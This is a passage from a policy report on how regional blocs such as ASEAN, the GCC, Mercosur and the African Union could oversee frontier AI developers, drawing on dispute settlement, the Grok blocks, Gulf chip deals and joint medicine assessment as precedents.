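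Doubts about the remedy explain where states took their few serious disputes. ASEAN members chose the WTO and the International Court of Justice over their own untested panels, and Qatar took its complaints to bodies outside the GCC. After the tyre dispute in Mercosur, every later complainant had good reason to expect years of argument and no repeal. Ferreira (2024), in *Teoria da juridificação de sistemas de solução de controvérsia*, grades Mercosur on the scale of obligation, precision and delegation that Abbott and colleagues proposed, and concludes that a central weakness of the system is that states can ignore its rulings.

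The African cases suggest another reason, which is that governments are reluctant to sue each other. Each has many interests at stake with its neighbours and could be the next defendant. When individuals could sue, they brought hundreds of cases, even though most of those who won got nothing. The first case between two states to reach the African Court was the Democratic Republic of Congo's complaint against Rwanda over the armed conflict in eastern Congo, filed in 2023.

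Governments would have several reasons to stay silent about harm from frontier AI. An injured state might depend on the host for computing capacity, hope to attract the same developer, or be unwilling to reveal how its systems failed. A quiet settlement could still give that state what it needed, but the bloc's other members would learn nothing about the model, and the same agents might attack them next.

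### Why a working court would still fit AI badly

Even if the bloc had a binding AI treaty and a trusted court, and the injured state were willing to complain about the host, that state would still face problems with time, evidence and remedy.

Under ASEAN's 2019 protocol, a case without an appeal could take 60 days of consultations, 45 to set up a panel, about 180 for its report and 60 for the officials to adopt it. The host would then have 60 days to comply, and the officials another 30 to authorise retaliation:

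60 + 45 + 180 + 60 + 60 + 30 = 435 days.

An appeal would add up to four months, and the host could ask for more time if it had to pass a law. Some cases would take less time than these limits allow. But California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face hack, and by then an ASEAN panel might have only just begun work. The protocol calls for everyone involved to speed up urgent cases, including those about perishable goods, but it gives the panel no stated power to order a temporary halt while it decides.

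A company that is not a party to the case holds most of the evidence, including the logs that would show what the agents did and whether the developer saw warnings beforehand. An ASEAN panel may ask anyone for information, but only member states have a duty to answer. The host state can pass on what it has, but if its regulator is weak, it may have nothing. That lack of records could even benefit the host, since the injured state would find it hard to prove that the host had overlooked a risk nobody had recorded.

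A state-to-state court would also judge the host state's conduct rather than the developer's. The injured state wants to know whether the developer tested its model properly and whether the fix works, but the court would decide whether the host passed the right law and took reasonable steps to apply it. A host could do both and still have a reckless developer on its territory, in which case the injured state would lose.

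Under the ASEAN protocol, if the injured state won and the host refused to comply, the injured state could suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs on the host's palm oil or car parts. The suspension has to match the harm from the breach and must end once the host complies, and compensation is voluntary. A host could therefore let an attack happen, change its law within the 60 days and owe nothing for the damage already done. The developer would pay nothing whether or not the host complied, unless the host's exporters complained enough for their government to act against the developer.

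These courts could still work reasonably well for making sure that each member has a functioning AI authority, and a bloc could leave incidents to those authorities. The Brazilian pesticide case shows that arbitrators can tell a state to put a common rule into its law. It is also easy to prove, without a company's records, that a state has not passed a law or named a regulator. A 14-month delay matters less for that kind of failure than for an attack in progress.

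The treaty could help by requiring a host to preserve relevant logs within a day of a neighbour's request and hand them over within a week. If the host refused, a court would have a simple breach to rule on. But the host can hand over only logs it can obtain, which depends on whether its own law gives it power over the developer.

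## Power over AI companies based elsewhere

A host state whose law lets it demand a developer's logs still needs a way to make a foreign company comply. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a bloc or member state can pressure them mainly by withholding something they want.

Pressure on foreign AI companies has worked on a small scale. In January 2026 Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. They lifted the blocks within about three weeks, after the company made promises. Twenty-one African states share a competition authority that can fine multinationals directly. The Gulf states have the land, electricity and money that developers need for data centres, but the best chips come from American companies, and the US government decides who may buy them.

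### What governments can withhold

| What the company wants | Who controls it | Where it is strongest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Telecoms regulators and courts | ASEAN, Brazil | Users can get round a block |
| Public contracts | Ministries and state-owned firms | GCC | Covers only the models the state buys |
| Sites and electricity | Planning authorities and utilities | GCC, Malaysia | The company can build elsewhere |
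| Capital | Sovereign wealth funds | GCC | Other investors can replace it |

A government can cut users off from a service within a day by ordering internet providers to block it. In August 2024, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked the social network X after it refused to remove certain accounts or name a legal representative in Brazil. The court let X return in October after it did both and paid its fines.

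Governments can also put pressure on developers less visibly, through public contracts. A health ministry can ask for a developer's safety reports in its tender documents without waiting for a new law, and Gulf governments are large enough customers for a developer to take the request seriously.

Investing in an AI company gives a government limited control over it. Gulf state funds have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but a minority shareholder can rarely decide when a company releases a model, and usually earns more if the company releases it sooner.

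### Bradford's conditions

*The Brussels Effect* (2012), by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of how one market's rules can govern companies worldwide. Bradford argued that the EU exports its rules without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. A company changes its product to sell in Europe, finds it cheaper to make one version than two, and sells the European version everywhere.

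The theory has five conditions. The market must be so large that leaving it costs a company more than complying. Its officials must be able to check on companies and punish them. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, or companies will follow another market's rules. The rules must target something that can't move away, such as consumers rather than capital. And the product must be difficult or expensive to split into regional versions.

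The injured state in the test case needs the last condition because the AI agents that attacked it were running in another country. For a bloc that only wants to protect its own users, a safer regional version would be enough.

#### Market size

The table gives rounded figures for 2025. No frontier developer is known to publish its sales by bloc, so the last column is based on a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue whose sales are proportional to each economy's share of world output.

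| | Population | GDP | Share of world output | Illustrative annual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 450 million | $21 trillion | 18% | $9 billion |
| ASEAN | 700 million | $4.1 trillion | 3.5% | $1.8 billion |
| Mercosur | 280 million | $3 trillion | 2.6% | $1.3 billion |
| African Union | 1.5 billion | $3 trillion | 2.6% | $1.3 billion |
| GCC | 60 million | $2.3 trillion | 2% | $1 billion |

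Actual sales also depend on how many people use AI and can pay for it. Microsoft estimated that about 64% of working-age people in the UAE and 61% in Singapore used AI in late 2025, the two highest rates in the world. The table may therefore understate the Gulf's value to a developer and overstate the African Union's. Brazil is also a large market, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it was one of the three countries that use ChatGPT most.

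The company's sales in a bloc limit the fines that bloc can credibly threaten. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.5 billion for this company, a sixth of its yearly sales in Europe. The same fine would exceed a year's sales in Mercosur, the African Union or the GCC, so the company would do better to leave than to pay. A smaller bloc should base its fines on regional sales, even though the fines would look weak next to Europe's. In ASEAN, for example, a fine of 10% of regional sales would be about $180 million.

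#### The other conditions

Most members of the four blocs lack regulatory capacity, though Singapore is ahead of its neighbours and the Gulf states could hire staff. None of the blocs meets the condition of having strict rules either, but governments could change that by agreement, unlike the size of their markets.

Users cannot easily move, whereas training can, so a duty on deployment meets the fourth condition better than a duty on training.

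AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a separate model for each country would be expensive, so the weights behind a chatbot are usually the same everywhere, but a developer can cheaply filter the chatbot's output by country. If a rule requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or protect its weights from theft, the developer will normally do the work once, and customers everywhere will benefit. A rule about what the chatbot may show its users will probably change the service only where the rule applies.

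### COMESA's competition authority

The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA) has 21 members, including Egypt, Ethiopia and Kenya. Its competition commission, based in Malawi, has reviewed mergers since 2013.

COMESA strengthened the commission's powers in regulations that came into force on 5 December 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *A New Era for Regional Merger Control* (2026). Companies previously had to notify the commission of a merger but could complete it before receiving approval. Mondaq's *COMESA Merger Control* explains that they must now wait. The maximum penalty is 10% of annual turnover, Businge reports in *COMESA tightens competition rules on cross-border deals, digital platforms*. A company has 45 days to pay a fine, after which the commission adds 2% of the fine for each day of delay, according to CM Advocates' *New COMESA Competition & Consumer Protection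 Regulations and Rules 2025*. An unpaid fine doubles 50 days after the deadline. Companies can appeal to the COMESA Court of Justice.

According to Bremer's *COMESA’s Increased Oversight Over the Digital Economy*, the new rules also set a separate threshold for notifying digital mergers and impose duties on how digital businesses behave. The threshold depends on the value of the deal, so the commission can review the purchase of a young AI company with hardly any revenue.

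Large companies have taken the commission seriously enough to lobby it. Natoolo reports in *Tech Giants Google, Safaricom Reviewed New COMESA Regulations* that Google and the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom commented on the draft regulations during a four-year review.

The commission has fined companies much less than its powers allow. In 2021 it fined the companies in a telecoms tower deal about $102,000, or 0.05% of their combined turnover in the region, for notifying the deal late. In 2023 it fined the Qatari broadcaster beIN and the Confederation of African Football $300,000 each over exclusive broadcasting contracts. More recently it fined Zambia Airways 2% of turnover, according to 256 Business News' *COMESA Competition Commission tightens oversight on mergers and consumer protection*. The beIN case shows that the commission can penalise a company based outside Africa, but it is not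 known to have fined a frontier developer.

COMESA's competition regulator could not enforce frontier AI rules under its present mandate. It can examine a developer's merger, its treatment of competitors or misleading claims it makes to consumers. It has also issued safety alerts about faulty cars and airbags. But competition law gives it no general power to order a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. Nigeria and South Africa, two of Africa's largest economies, are also outside COMESA.

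The most useful part of the design is the merger rule. Under the old regulations, a merger was legally unenforceable if the companies failed to report it to the commission, so they had a reason to come forward. A fine is harder to collect from a company with no property in the region, and the commission might need help from a national court. An AI authority could copy the merger rule by making contracts for a frontier model unenforceable unless the developer had registered it. A bank or phone company would then ask for proof of registration before signing, even if the authority had never contacted the developer.

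### The Grok restrictions

In early January 2026, people were using Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images without consent. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI demanding safeguards. X replied that users could report offending images, but the regulator found this reply insufficient, according to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026).

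| January 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | Malaysia sends its notices; X replies on the 7th and 9th |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok, the first country to do so |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 14 | X announces that it will disable some image editing in countries where it is illegal |
| 15–16 | The Philippines announces and imposes a block; ASEAN's digital ministers meet in Hanoi |
| 21 | The Philippines lifts its block |
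| About 23 | Malaysia lifts its block |
| 31 | Indonesia restores access on conditions |

The three governments could move quickly because they used laws they already had. The Philippines used its Cybercrime Prevention Act to order internet providers to take Grok down (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Philippines Joins Regional Action to Address Concerns Over Generative AI Tools*, 2026). All three also had experience of blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales (Trajano, *Grok*, RSIS commentary, 2026), so their regulators knew how to write the order and whom to send it to.

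#### What the company conceded

After the Indonesian and Malaysian orders, X promised to block the images "in countries where it is illegal." NTD's *Philippines to End Ban on X's AI Chatbot Grok* reports that the promise followed mounting criticism, and Britain was also investigating by then, so it is impossible to tell how much the Southeast Asian orders influenced X.

The later promises are easier to trace. Newswav's *Philippines lifts ban on Musk's Grok AI after content changes* reports that xAI agreed to modify Grok for the Philippine market and remove its ability to produce pornography and deepfakes. X committed in writing to concrete steps in Indonesia. Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* quotes an Indonesian official describing access as conditional and open to review at any time. The Jakarta Post (2026) reported that Malaysia's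 regulator confirmed X had added security measures but did not specify them.

These were real concessions, and the governments obtained them in days or weeks, whereas an ASEAN dispute panel could take over 400 days. But the public knows little about what the company changed, and each government had to accept a separate assurance. None of the governments is known to have published an independent test of the modified chatbot.

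#### ASEAN's absence

ASEAN is not known to have played any part in the restrictions, although its digital ministers met just after two members had blocked Grok and while another was doing so. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which the ministers adopted on 16 January, promises more policy harmonisation and "collective safety efforts" on AI but does not mention Grok or deepfakes. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, which the declaration names as a means of cooperation, did not yet formally exist.

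Henry Aguda, technology secretary of the Philippines, which held the ASEAN chair, suggested that the members' different responses to the episode could help them align their AI policies, according to MLex. Trajano warned that without common standards, companies would face a patchwork of rules and people would be least protected where safeguards were weakest.

Frontier risks would be harder for a regulator to handle than Grok was. Anyone with a phone could see Grok's offending images, which the law already forbade, but a regulator can't tell from outside whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Waiting for public proof would be disastrous. Blocking a chatbot also wouldn't stop agents attacking from abroad. For these risks, a government would have to use the threat of a block to obtain documents and tests before anything went wrong.

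### Data centres and chips in the Gulf

The UAE is planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States. Abu Dhabi-backed G42 is developing the one-gigawatt cluster at its centre, Stargate UAE, with American partners. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Musk and said in November 2025 that it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*. Hours later, the US government authorised up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, which for Humain was less than 6% of the number it had said it would buy.

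American officials have used this dependence to set conditions. When they let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE in 2024, G42 had to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms, according to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*. The 2025 approvals required "rigorous security and reporting" from both companies, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*.

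#### The July 2026 rule

The balance then moved towards the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains a rule that took effect on 10 July. It removes the licence requirement for sending advanced chips to the UAE's government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Saudi Arabia received no similar exemption.

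Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, point out that the security conditions, including limits on remote use of the data centres from China, were attached to the licences and so ended when the licences did. They found no new security commitment from the UAE in return.

The UAE's victory may not last. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless the US government acts. Under the rule, both are expected to become American companies by then or apply again. Members of Congress were also pushing in November to add new chip controls to the annual defence bill.

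#### Who holds the leverage

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the United States can extract concessions because nobody else can supply such chips at scale. The July rule shows that the United States does not always try to do so, and that a rich state with energy and a useful military position can bargain well. Still, the UAE won permission to buy, which the American government can withdraw.

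In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" to describe how a host government's bargaining position improves once a foreign company has built a mine or an oil well, because the company can't take it away. A data centre is different. The host gains power over the building, but the chips age within a few years, so their supplier regains power with each new generation.

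The American conditions concern China, diversion of chips and theft, and none is known to require tests for dangerous capabilities. But a Gulf state could use the same method for safety by supplying land and electricity only to operators that kept logs, admitted inspectors and obeyed an emergency order to stop. G42 would be an easy place to begin while Abu Dhabi still controls it. If G42 becomes mostly American-owned, as Emirati officials have reportedly promised, the UAE will lose some of that control.

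Competition for investment pushes Gulf governments to give up some of their power over foreign companies. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let some data centres on its soil operate under a foreign country's law. If a developer's computers were in such a centre, Saudi Arabia might have no right to the logs needed by a neighbouring country that had been harmed.

The GCC could in theory adopt the same safety conditions for all six members, so that developers could not play them off against each other. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia have negotiated with Washington separately, and the UAE has obtained better terms. The UAE would have to be persuaded to share that advantage.

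### When developers stay away

Developers have already kept products out of strict markets. In 2023 OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users for about four weeks after the data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. ChatGPT returned with age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next models for text and images in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. It also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil that month, after the data protection authority had ordered it to stop training on users' posts. The authority lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users and let them refuse.

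Italy and Brazil gained something and lost little, but both are large markets and neither asked for much. A developer deciding whether to stay in a region will compare its profit there with the cost of the rule, including any fines. It may also leave a region where it could still make money, to discourage other governments from copying the rule. Meta has blocked news on its platforms in Canada since 2023 rather than pay publishers for it, probably in part because it feared having to pay in other countries too.

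A frontier AI company's withdrawal could leave a region less safe. Hospitals and banks there would lose models that find flaws in their software, while attackers abroad could keep using them. Some users would switch to Chinese models that anyone can download and run. A government could regulate the local companies that host those models, but it would have no service to block, and the developers might not respond to its requests.

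A bloc can reduce these risks by asking developers for what they already do elsewhere. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already write safety frameworks and risk assessments for California and the EU. Sending a copy to a regulator in Jakarta or Nairobi would take almost no extra work, and hardly any company would give up a market to avoid it. Companies are more likely to withdraw if a bloc demands a new test or access to model weights.

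### Acting alone or as a bloc

The Grok case is good evidence that states can make an AI company respond without a bloc. Nigeria's case against Meta also supports this. Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, and Meta warned in court papers that it might have to shut down Facebook and Instagram in the country, but both stayed available. Waiting for a bloc to agree can also mean missing the weeks when blocking a service would help most.

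But Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are among the largest markets in their regions, and Malaysia and the Philippines are not small. By the same rough method, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would earn about $190 million a year in Malaysia and $7 million in Laos. If each country required its own safety test, costing $20 million a year, the developer would have reason to stay in Malaysia and leave Laos. If all eleven ASEAN members accepted one test, the developer would pay $20 million to keep sales of $1.8 billion.

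A small state also has more to fear from other governments. In November 2026 the United States restricted technology shipments to seven Southeast Asian companies over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026). The restrictions were unrelated to AI safety rules, but a government that depends on American chips will remember them when an American developer complains. Trajano notes that even Britain's action on Grok led to a row with the United States. The United States would find it more awkward to punish all eleven ASEAN members than a single state.

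National action therefore works for a government with a large market that wants to stop a visible harm, but much less well for one with a small market, or for any government that wants information a developer would rather keep. ASEAN could help by having its members agree in advance on what a developer must provide before any of them restores access, such as incident logs and a test by outside experts. Each government would still decide whether to block and issue its own order under its own law. Under such an agreement, xAI would have had to satisfy one list of requirements in January 2026 instead of making three private arrangements.

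Such an agreement would burden some members more than others. The Philippines could block a chatbot and lose little beyond the service itself. Malaysia, whose data centres in Johor need American chips, might decide that acting on a neighbour's complaint was not worth risking its supply.

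## Shared technical standards and joint product assessment

Regional blocs have done best when their members shared technical work and each government kept the final decision. ASEAN members regulate cosmetics with common lists of banned and permitted ingredients. The Gulf states accept one safety mark on toys and many household appliances. Regulators in southern Africa have assessed more than 300 medicines together since 2013.

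A bloc could assess frontier AI models in much the same way as medicines. But developers would have less reason to take part than drug companies do, and tests of AI models are far less reliable than tests of medicines.

### Four forms of technical cooperation

When states adopt identical standards, a product must meet the same requirements in all of them, but each state may still check it separately. Mutual recognition removes the repeated check, because one state accepts another's certificate or approval. In a joint assessment, regulators from several states examine a product together. Reliance means one regulator uses another's assessment in reaching its own decision. The World Health Organization's definition, given in *Collaborative reliance in medicine safety and quality regulation*, also covers reliance on a "trusted institution" that is not a regulator.

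| Form | What the states share | What each state still does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical standards | The requirements | Checks products and punishes violations | ASEAN's cosmetic ingredient lists |
| Mutual recognition | The result of a check | Polices its own market | Certificates for the Gulf safety mark |
| Joint assessment | The work of checking | Approves or rejects the product | Zazibona, for medicines in southern Africa |
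| Reliance | A finished assessment | Reads it and decides | Zambia's approval of an HIV drug |

Mutual recognition takes the most trust, since a state must admit products its own officials have not examined. Reliance takes less trust and can be very fast. In November 2025 Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe followed after 18, according to allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time*. Both could work that quickly only because authorities they trusted had already done the long review, and a WHO procedure gave them access to those assessments.

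### ASEAN's cosmetics rules

In the early 2000s, several ASEAN members required companies to register a cosmetic and wait for approval before selling it. The agreement ministers signed in 2003 contained two ways to reduce this work (ASEAN, 2003). One was a mutual recognition arrangement, under which members could accept each other's product approvals. The other was the ASEAN Cosmetic Directive, which replaced approval with notification. A company now notifies the national authority before selling a product, keeps a file on its ingredients and safety, and takes responsibility for the product. The authority does most of its checking after the product goes on sale.

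The directive has no direct effect, so each member had to put it into national law. The Philippines did so with two administrative orders in 2005, according to its Food and Drug Administration. *Cosmetic Compliance in ASEAN*, a guide from Oxbio, which sells compliance services, gives the common start date as 1 January 2008. Article 12 of ASEAN's *Cosmetic Directive* let members keep allowing non-conforming products for another 36 months. Singapore and Malaysia switched to notification in 2008, and Indonesia did so in January 2011, just as the extra time ran out.

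A company must still notify each ASEAN state separately and name a responsible person there, as Oxbio explains. The company saves work mainly because it can sell the same formula in every member state.

#### How the lists change

A committee of national regulators and a scientific body under it update the ingredient lists and can set precise limits. For example, every member except Myanmar agreed to allow climbazole, an anti-dandruff ingredient, at up to 2% in shampoo and 0.5% in hair conditioner and some other products, according to a Philippine FDA notice. Companies had 18 months, until November 2023, to comply.

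Members do not always apply changes at the same time. The Philippine FDA reported that when the committee adopted another change, Vietnam took a 24-month grace period and Malaysia asked for time to consult at home. The rules then differ somewhat between countries for a year or two, but a slow member delays the change only in its own market.

#### What inspections have found

National authorities can inspect a company's product file with or without warning, take samples and order recalls, according to GlobalCosing's *What is the Role of the Cosmetic Regulatory Authority under the Directive?* (2025). ASEAN is not known to publish region-wide results of these inspections, but some countries report their own. Indonesia's drug and food agency, for example, announced in late 2024 that it had found 55 cosmetics containing banned or dangerous substances over the previous year.

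The Indonesian figure shows that inspectors catch some violations, but not how many they miss. Notification has made cosmetics easier to sell, which was the agreement's main purpose, but without comparable figures from before and after 2008, there is no way to tell whether it has made them safer.

Checking after sale is reasonable for lipstick because a bad batch usually harms few people before a recall. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do its worst damage before any inspector reviewed its file. A bloc could update its standards the way the ASEAN committee does, but it would need to assess the most capable models before release.

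### The Gulf's mark and central drug registration

The GCC Standardization Organization in Riyadh runs the Gulf conformity mark, a "G" that manufacturers put on their products. Toys have needed it since 2014 and many household appliances since 2016. The technical rules closely follow the EU's. Manufacturers of higher-risk appliances, such as hair dryers and heaters, need a certificate from a testing company that the organisation has approved, while those making lower-risk appliances can rely on their own declaration.

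All the Gulf states accept the same certificate, so the arrangement is mutual recognition based on identical standards. Some national requirements remain. Saudi Arabia, for example, makes importers register products and shipments on its own online platform, Saber.

The Gulf states did not each have to build a large laboratory, because private companies test products and manufacturers pay them. Approving private testers could also help a bloc with few AI specialists. But a tester that depends on a handful of developers for its income has a reason to be lenient with them. The bloc could reduce that risk by choosing the tester and collecting the fee from the developer.

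The Gulf's central drug registration, approved in May 1999, leaves more work to national governments. *Regulatory Aspects of Pharmaceuticals’ Exports in Gulf Cooperation Council Countries*, published in 2011, describes the procedure at that time. A company sent eight complete files and 17 samples to the Gulf health ministers' executive office in Riyadh. The office forwarded a file to each member state, which studied it and returned a recommendation. An accredited laboratory tested the drug. After central approval, the company still had to complete each country's paperwork and pay its fees. Companies could instead choose a decentralised route.

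Under this arrangement, the states shared their conclusions but duplicated much of the reading. Southern African regulators, who had far fewer staff, divided the reading among themselves.

### How Zazibona assesses a medicine

Zazibona is named after Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose medicines regulators started it in 2013. The regulators had large backlogs, high staff turnover and too few people who could assess complex products. Zazibona is now part of a Southern African Development Community (SADC) programme. All 16 SADC countries had joined in some capacity by 2021, but only nine were active members, meaning they could assess medicines and inspect factories themselves.

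Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, set out the original procedure:

1. The company sends the same file to every country where it wants to sell the medicine, pays each country's fee and asks for a joint assessment. At least two of the countries must be active members.
2. A coordinator assigns one country to review the file and another to carry out a second review. The company agrees in writing to the joint process.
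3. The two countries write their reports, and the WHO checks the quality.
4. Assessors from all the active countries discuss the reports at a meeting held every three months. They send the company's questions back through the national regulators, and the company usually goes through two rounds.
5. If the factory needs an inspection, a team from several countries visits it. This takes about 90 days, including the review of any corrections.
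6. The assessors recommend for or against the medicine. Each country then makes its own decision.

Because the recommendation has no legal force, governments kept the power to decide and their fees, so Zazibona could start quickly. But the company had to deal with each regulator separately, and some regulators sent out the questions late or not at all.

Regulators have since changed the order. SADC's medicines regulators proposed a "semi-centralised" process in *Proposal to Applicants for Dossier Processing Fee (ZaZiBoNa)* (2022), published by South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA. Under BOMRA's *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration* (2025), a company obtains the Zazibona recommendation first and then applies in Botswana with the same file. It must also submit all of Zazibona's questions, its own answers and a signed declaration that the file has not changed. Botswana decides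 within 90 days. SAHPRA (2026) has introduced a similar reliance route in South Africa.

#### The results

By October 2019, Zazibona had considered 289 products and finished assessing 203 of them. Of those 203, 56% received a positive recommendation, 20% received a negative one, and companies withdrew the other 24%. The total had reached 333 by December 2021, according to *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022). The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, against a target of nine. Up to 2019, the yearly median ranged from five to 18 months.

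A positive recommendation did not always lead to national approval. *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa* (Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman in which 152 of 235 products, or 64.7%, obtained registration after joint assessment. The figure does not show how many countries registered each product, so a medicine registered in one country may count the same as one registered in nine.

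East Africa has a similar joint procedure, and figures for each regulator there show how large the difference can be. *Harmonization of medical products regulation* (Ndomondo-Sigonda, Miot and colleagues, 2021) examined 15 applications that had gone through the procedure.

| Regulator | Products registered, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Tanzania (mainland) | 15 |
| Kenya | 13 |
| Rwanda | 9 |
| Uganda | 7 |
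| Burundi | 1 |
| Zanzibar | 1 |

Every product was on at least one country's register, but the six regulators together had granted only 46 of a possible 90 registrations. Companies may have had little interest in selling in the smallest markets, so the regulators are not necessarily to blame for the whole shortfall.

#### Whether joint assessment saves time

Sithole and colleagues compared Zazibona's 12-month median with national approval times of over 650 days in some member countries in 2020. The comparison makes Zazibona look slightly faster than it is, since a company with a recommendation must still wait for national approval. In a 2021 questionnaire, only two of the nine active regulators thought that joint assessment led to faster approvals. Drug companies were more favourable in a separate survey. But *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry*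 (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023) reports an industry survey in which no company had received its joint report on time.

Niyibizi and colleagues report that the median joint review under the East African procedure fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. National registration then took a median of seven months, although the target was three.

The regulators were much more certain of other benefits. All nine said that Zazibona had trained their assessors, let them share information, and allowed companies to answer one list of questions instead of several. Joint assessment is also cheap. Dube-Mwedzi and Suleman put the cost of a joint recommendation at $2,768.

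### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union is now trying joint assessment across the continent. In February 2019, its Assembly adopted the treaty creating the African Medicines Agency (AMA). The treaty entered into force in November 2021, after 15 ratifications. The Malabo Convention on cybersecurity took nine years to reach the same number.

By late October 2026, 34 of the AU's 55 members had ratified the African Medicines Agency (AMA) treaty, according to allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026). The agency, based in Kigali, has operated since October 2025. On 26 October 2026 it swore in seven expert committees on subjects such as vaccines, clinical trials and medical devices, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). The committees will evaluate data, inspect factories and write recommendations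 for national regulators.

The AMA cannot authorise a medicine for sale. In *The African Medicines Agency*, Ismail, Darko and colleagues (2026) contrast it with the European Medicines Agency, whose assessments lead to EU-wide authorisations. They argue that leaving decisions to national regulators was critical to winning ratifications. Delese Mimi Darko is the AMA's director general and has an interest in defending its design, but the speed of ratification supports the argument.

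The agency plans to start with a core staff of 43 and add about 150 more between 2026 and 2030. By December 2025, 31 states had ratified its treaty, but Nigeria and South Africa had not. Those two countries have some of the continent's strongest regulators, and states outside the treaty can still take part in the agency's technical work. It is too early to say how often national authorities will follow the agency's opinions.

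### Why these cases went further

In all of these cases, the members had a respected outside standard to copy, so no government had to accept a neighbour's rules as better than its own. ASEAN took its ingredient lists largely from the EU, and Zazibona uses guidelines from the WHO, the European Medicines Agency and an international council of drug regulators. A copied standard can become outdated, however. One entry in ASEAN's list of colouring agents came from an EU directive that the EU later replaced, and the Philippine FDA said members had to review the entry.

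Companies also wanted the cooperation to succeed. An industry association brings proposals to ASEAN's cosmetics meetings. In southern Africa, a company can prepare one main file for nine countries (SADC, 2024). Darko wrote in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that a vaccine manufacturer had asked whether the AMA could save it from going through a completely separate process in every country, a question she had heard throughout her career.

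Regular meetings kept Zazibona's work going. Its assessors met 24 times in six years, with member countries taking turns to host and pay. Six countries opened a version for animal medicines to applications in 2022, but it stalled because regulators had no assessors to spare and no money for meetings, according to *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa*. It has since resumed.

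Governments joined readily because they could still make their own decisions, which is also the main reason for the delays. In the 2021 questionnaire, however, all nine regulators said a regional medicines authority would be the best solution if the law allowed it.

Mercosur's record shows that technical subjects are not always easier. Arnold found that its technical regulations took about 4.3 times as long to reach national law as its tariff rules. One likely reason is that Mercosur's members had to incorporate each new regulation separately, with no agreed deadline, while ASEAN's cosmetics committee sets a deadline and lets a slow member ask for more time.

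The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Mercosur. Arnold counted every Mercosur technical regulation over 14 years, whereas the examples from the other regions, cosmetics and medicines, are among their best-known successes. A full count of ASEAN's technical agreements might look much more like Mercosur's.

### One evaluation file for each AI model

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent would be a single evaluation file for each model. Members able to test models would share the testing, and each member would decide how its own people and institutions may use the model.

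Medicine files hold the scientific evidence in modules that are the same for every country, while a separate module holds country-specific material, such as forms and labels. An AI file could be divided in the same way.

| Part of the file | Contents | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Common | Exact model version; safety framework and risk assessment; results of dangerous-capability tests and how the developer ran them; safeguards; protection of the weights; past incidents and fixes | Two testing bodies from different members, on behalf of all |
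| National | Local contact for emergencies; languages supported; planned uses in public services, banking or health; compliance with national law | Each member |

The developer would send the file to one regional office, which would track its progress. Eight of Zazibona's nine active regulators named the lack of central submission and tracking as a problem, so it makes sense to start with both. The office would choose a lead tester and a second tester, and merge the members' questions into one list. The testers would check the developer's claims, run some tests of their own and write an opinion. A government could then let its hospitals and ministries use the model, allow it only with extra safeguards, or keep it out of sensitive work.

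The process would have to be much faster than Zazibona's. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 110 days, or growing about tenfold a year. If an opinion took 12 months, newer models would have far surpassed the one it described. The testers could issue a first opinion within, say, 30 days and add to it later. National delays would also need a limit, so the opinion could apply automatically in any state that did not object within a month, much as amendments to the shipping pollution treaty do. Some governments would see this as giving up control of the decision.

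#### Who could do the testing

No member of the four blocs is known to test frontier models on the scale of the British or American government institutes, but several have people who could begin testing them.

| Bloc | Where the skills are | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
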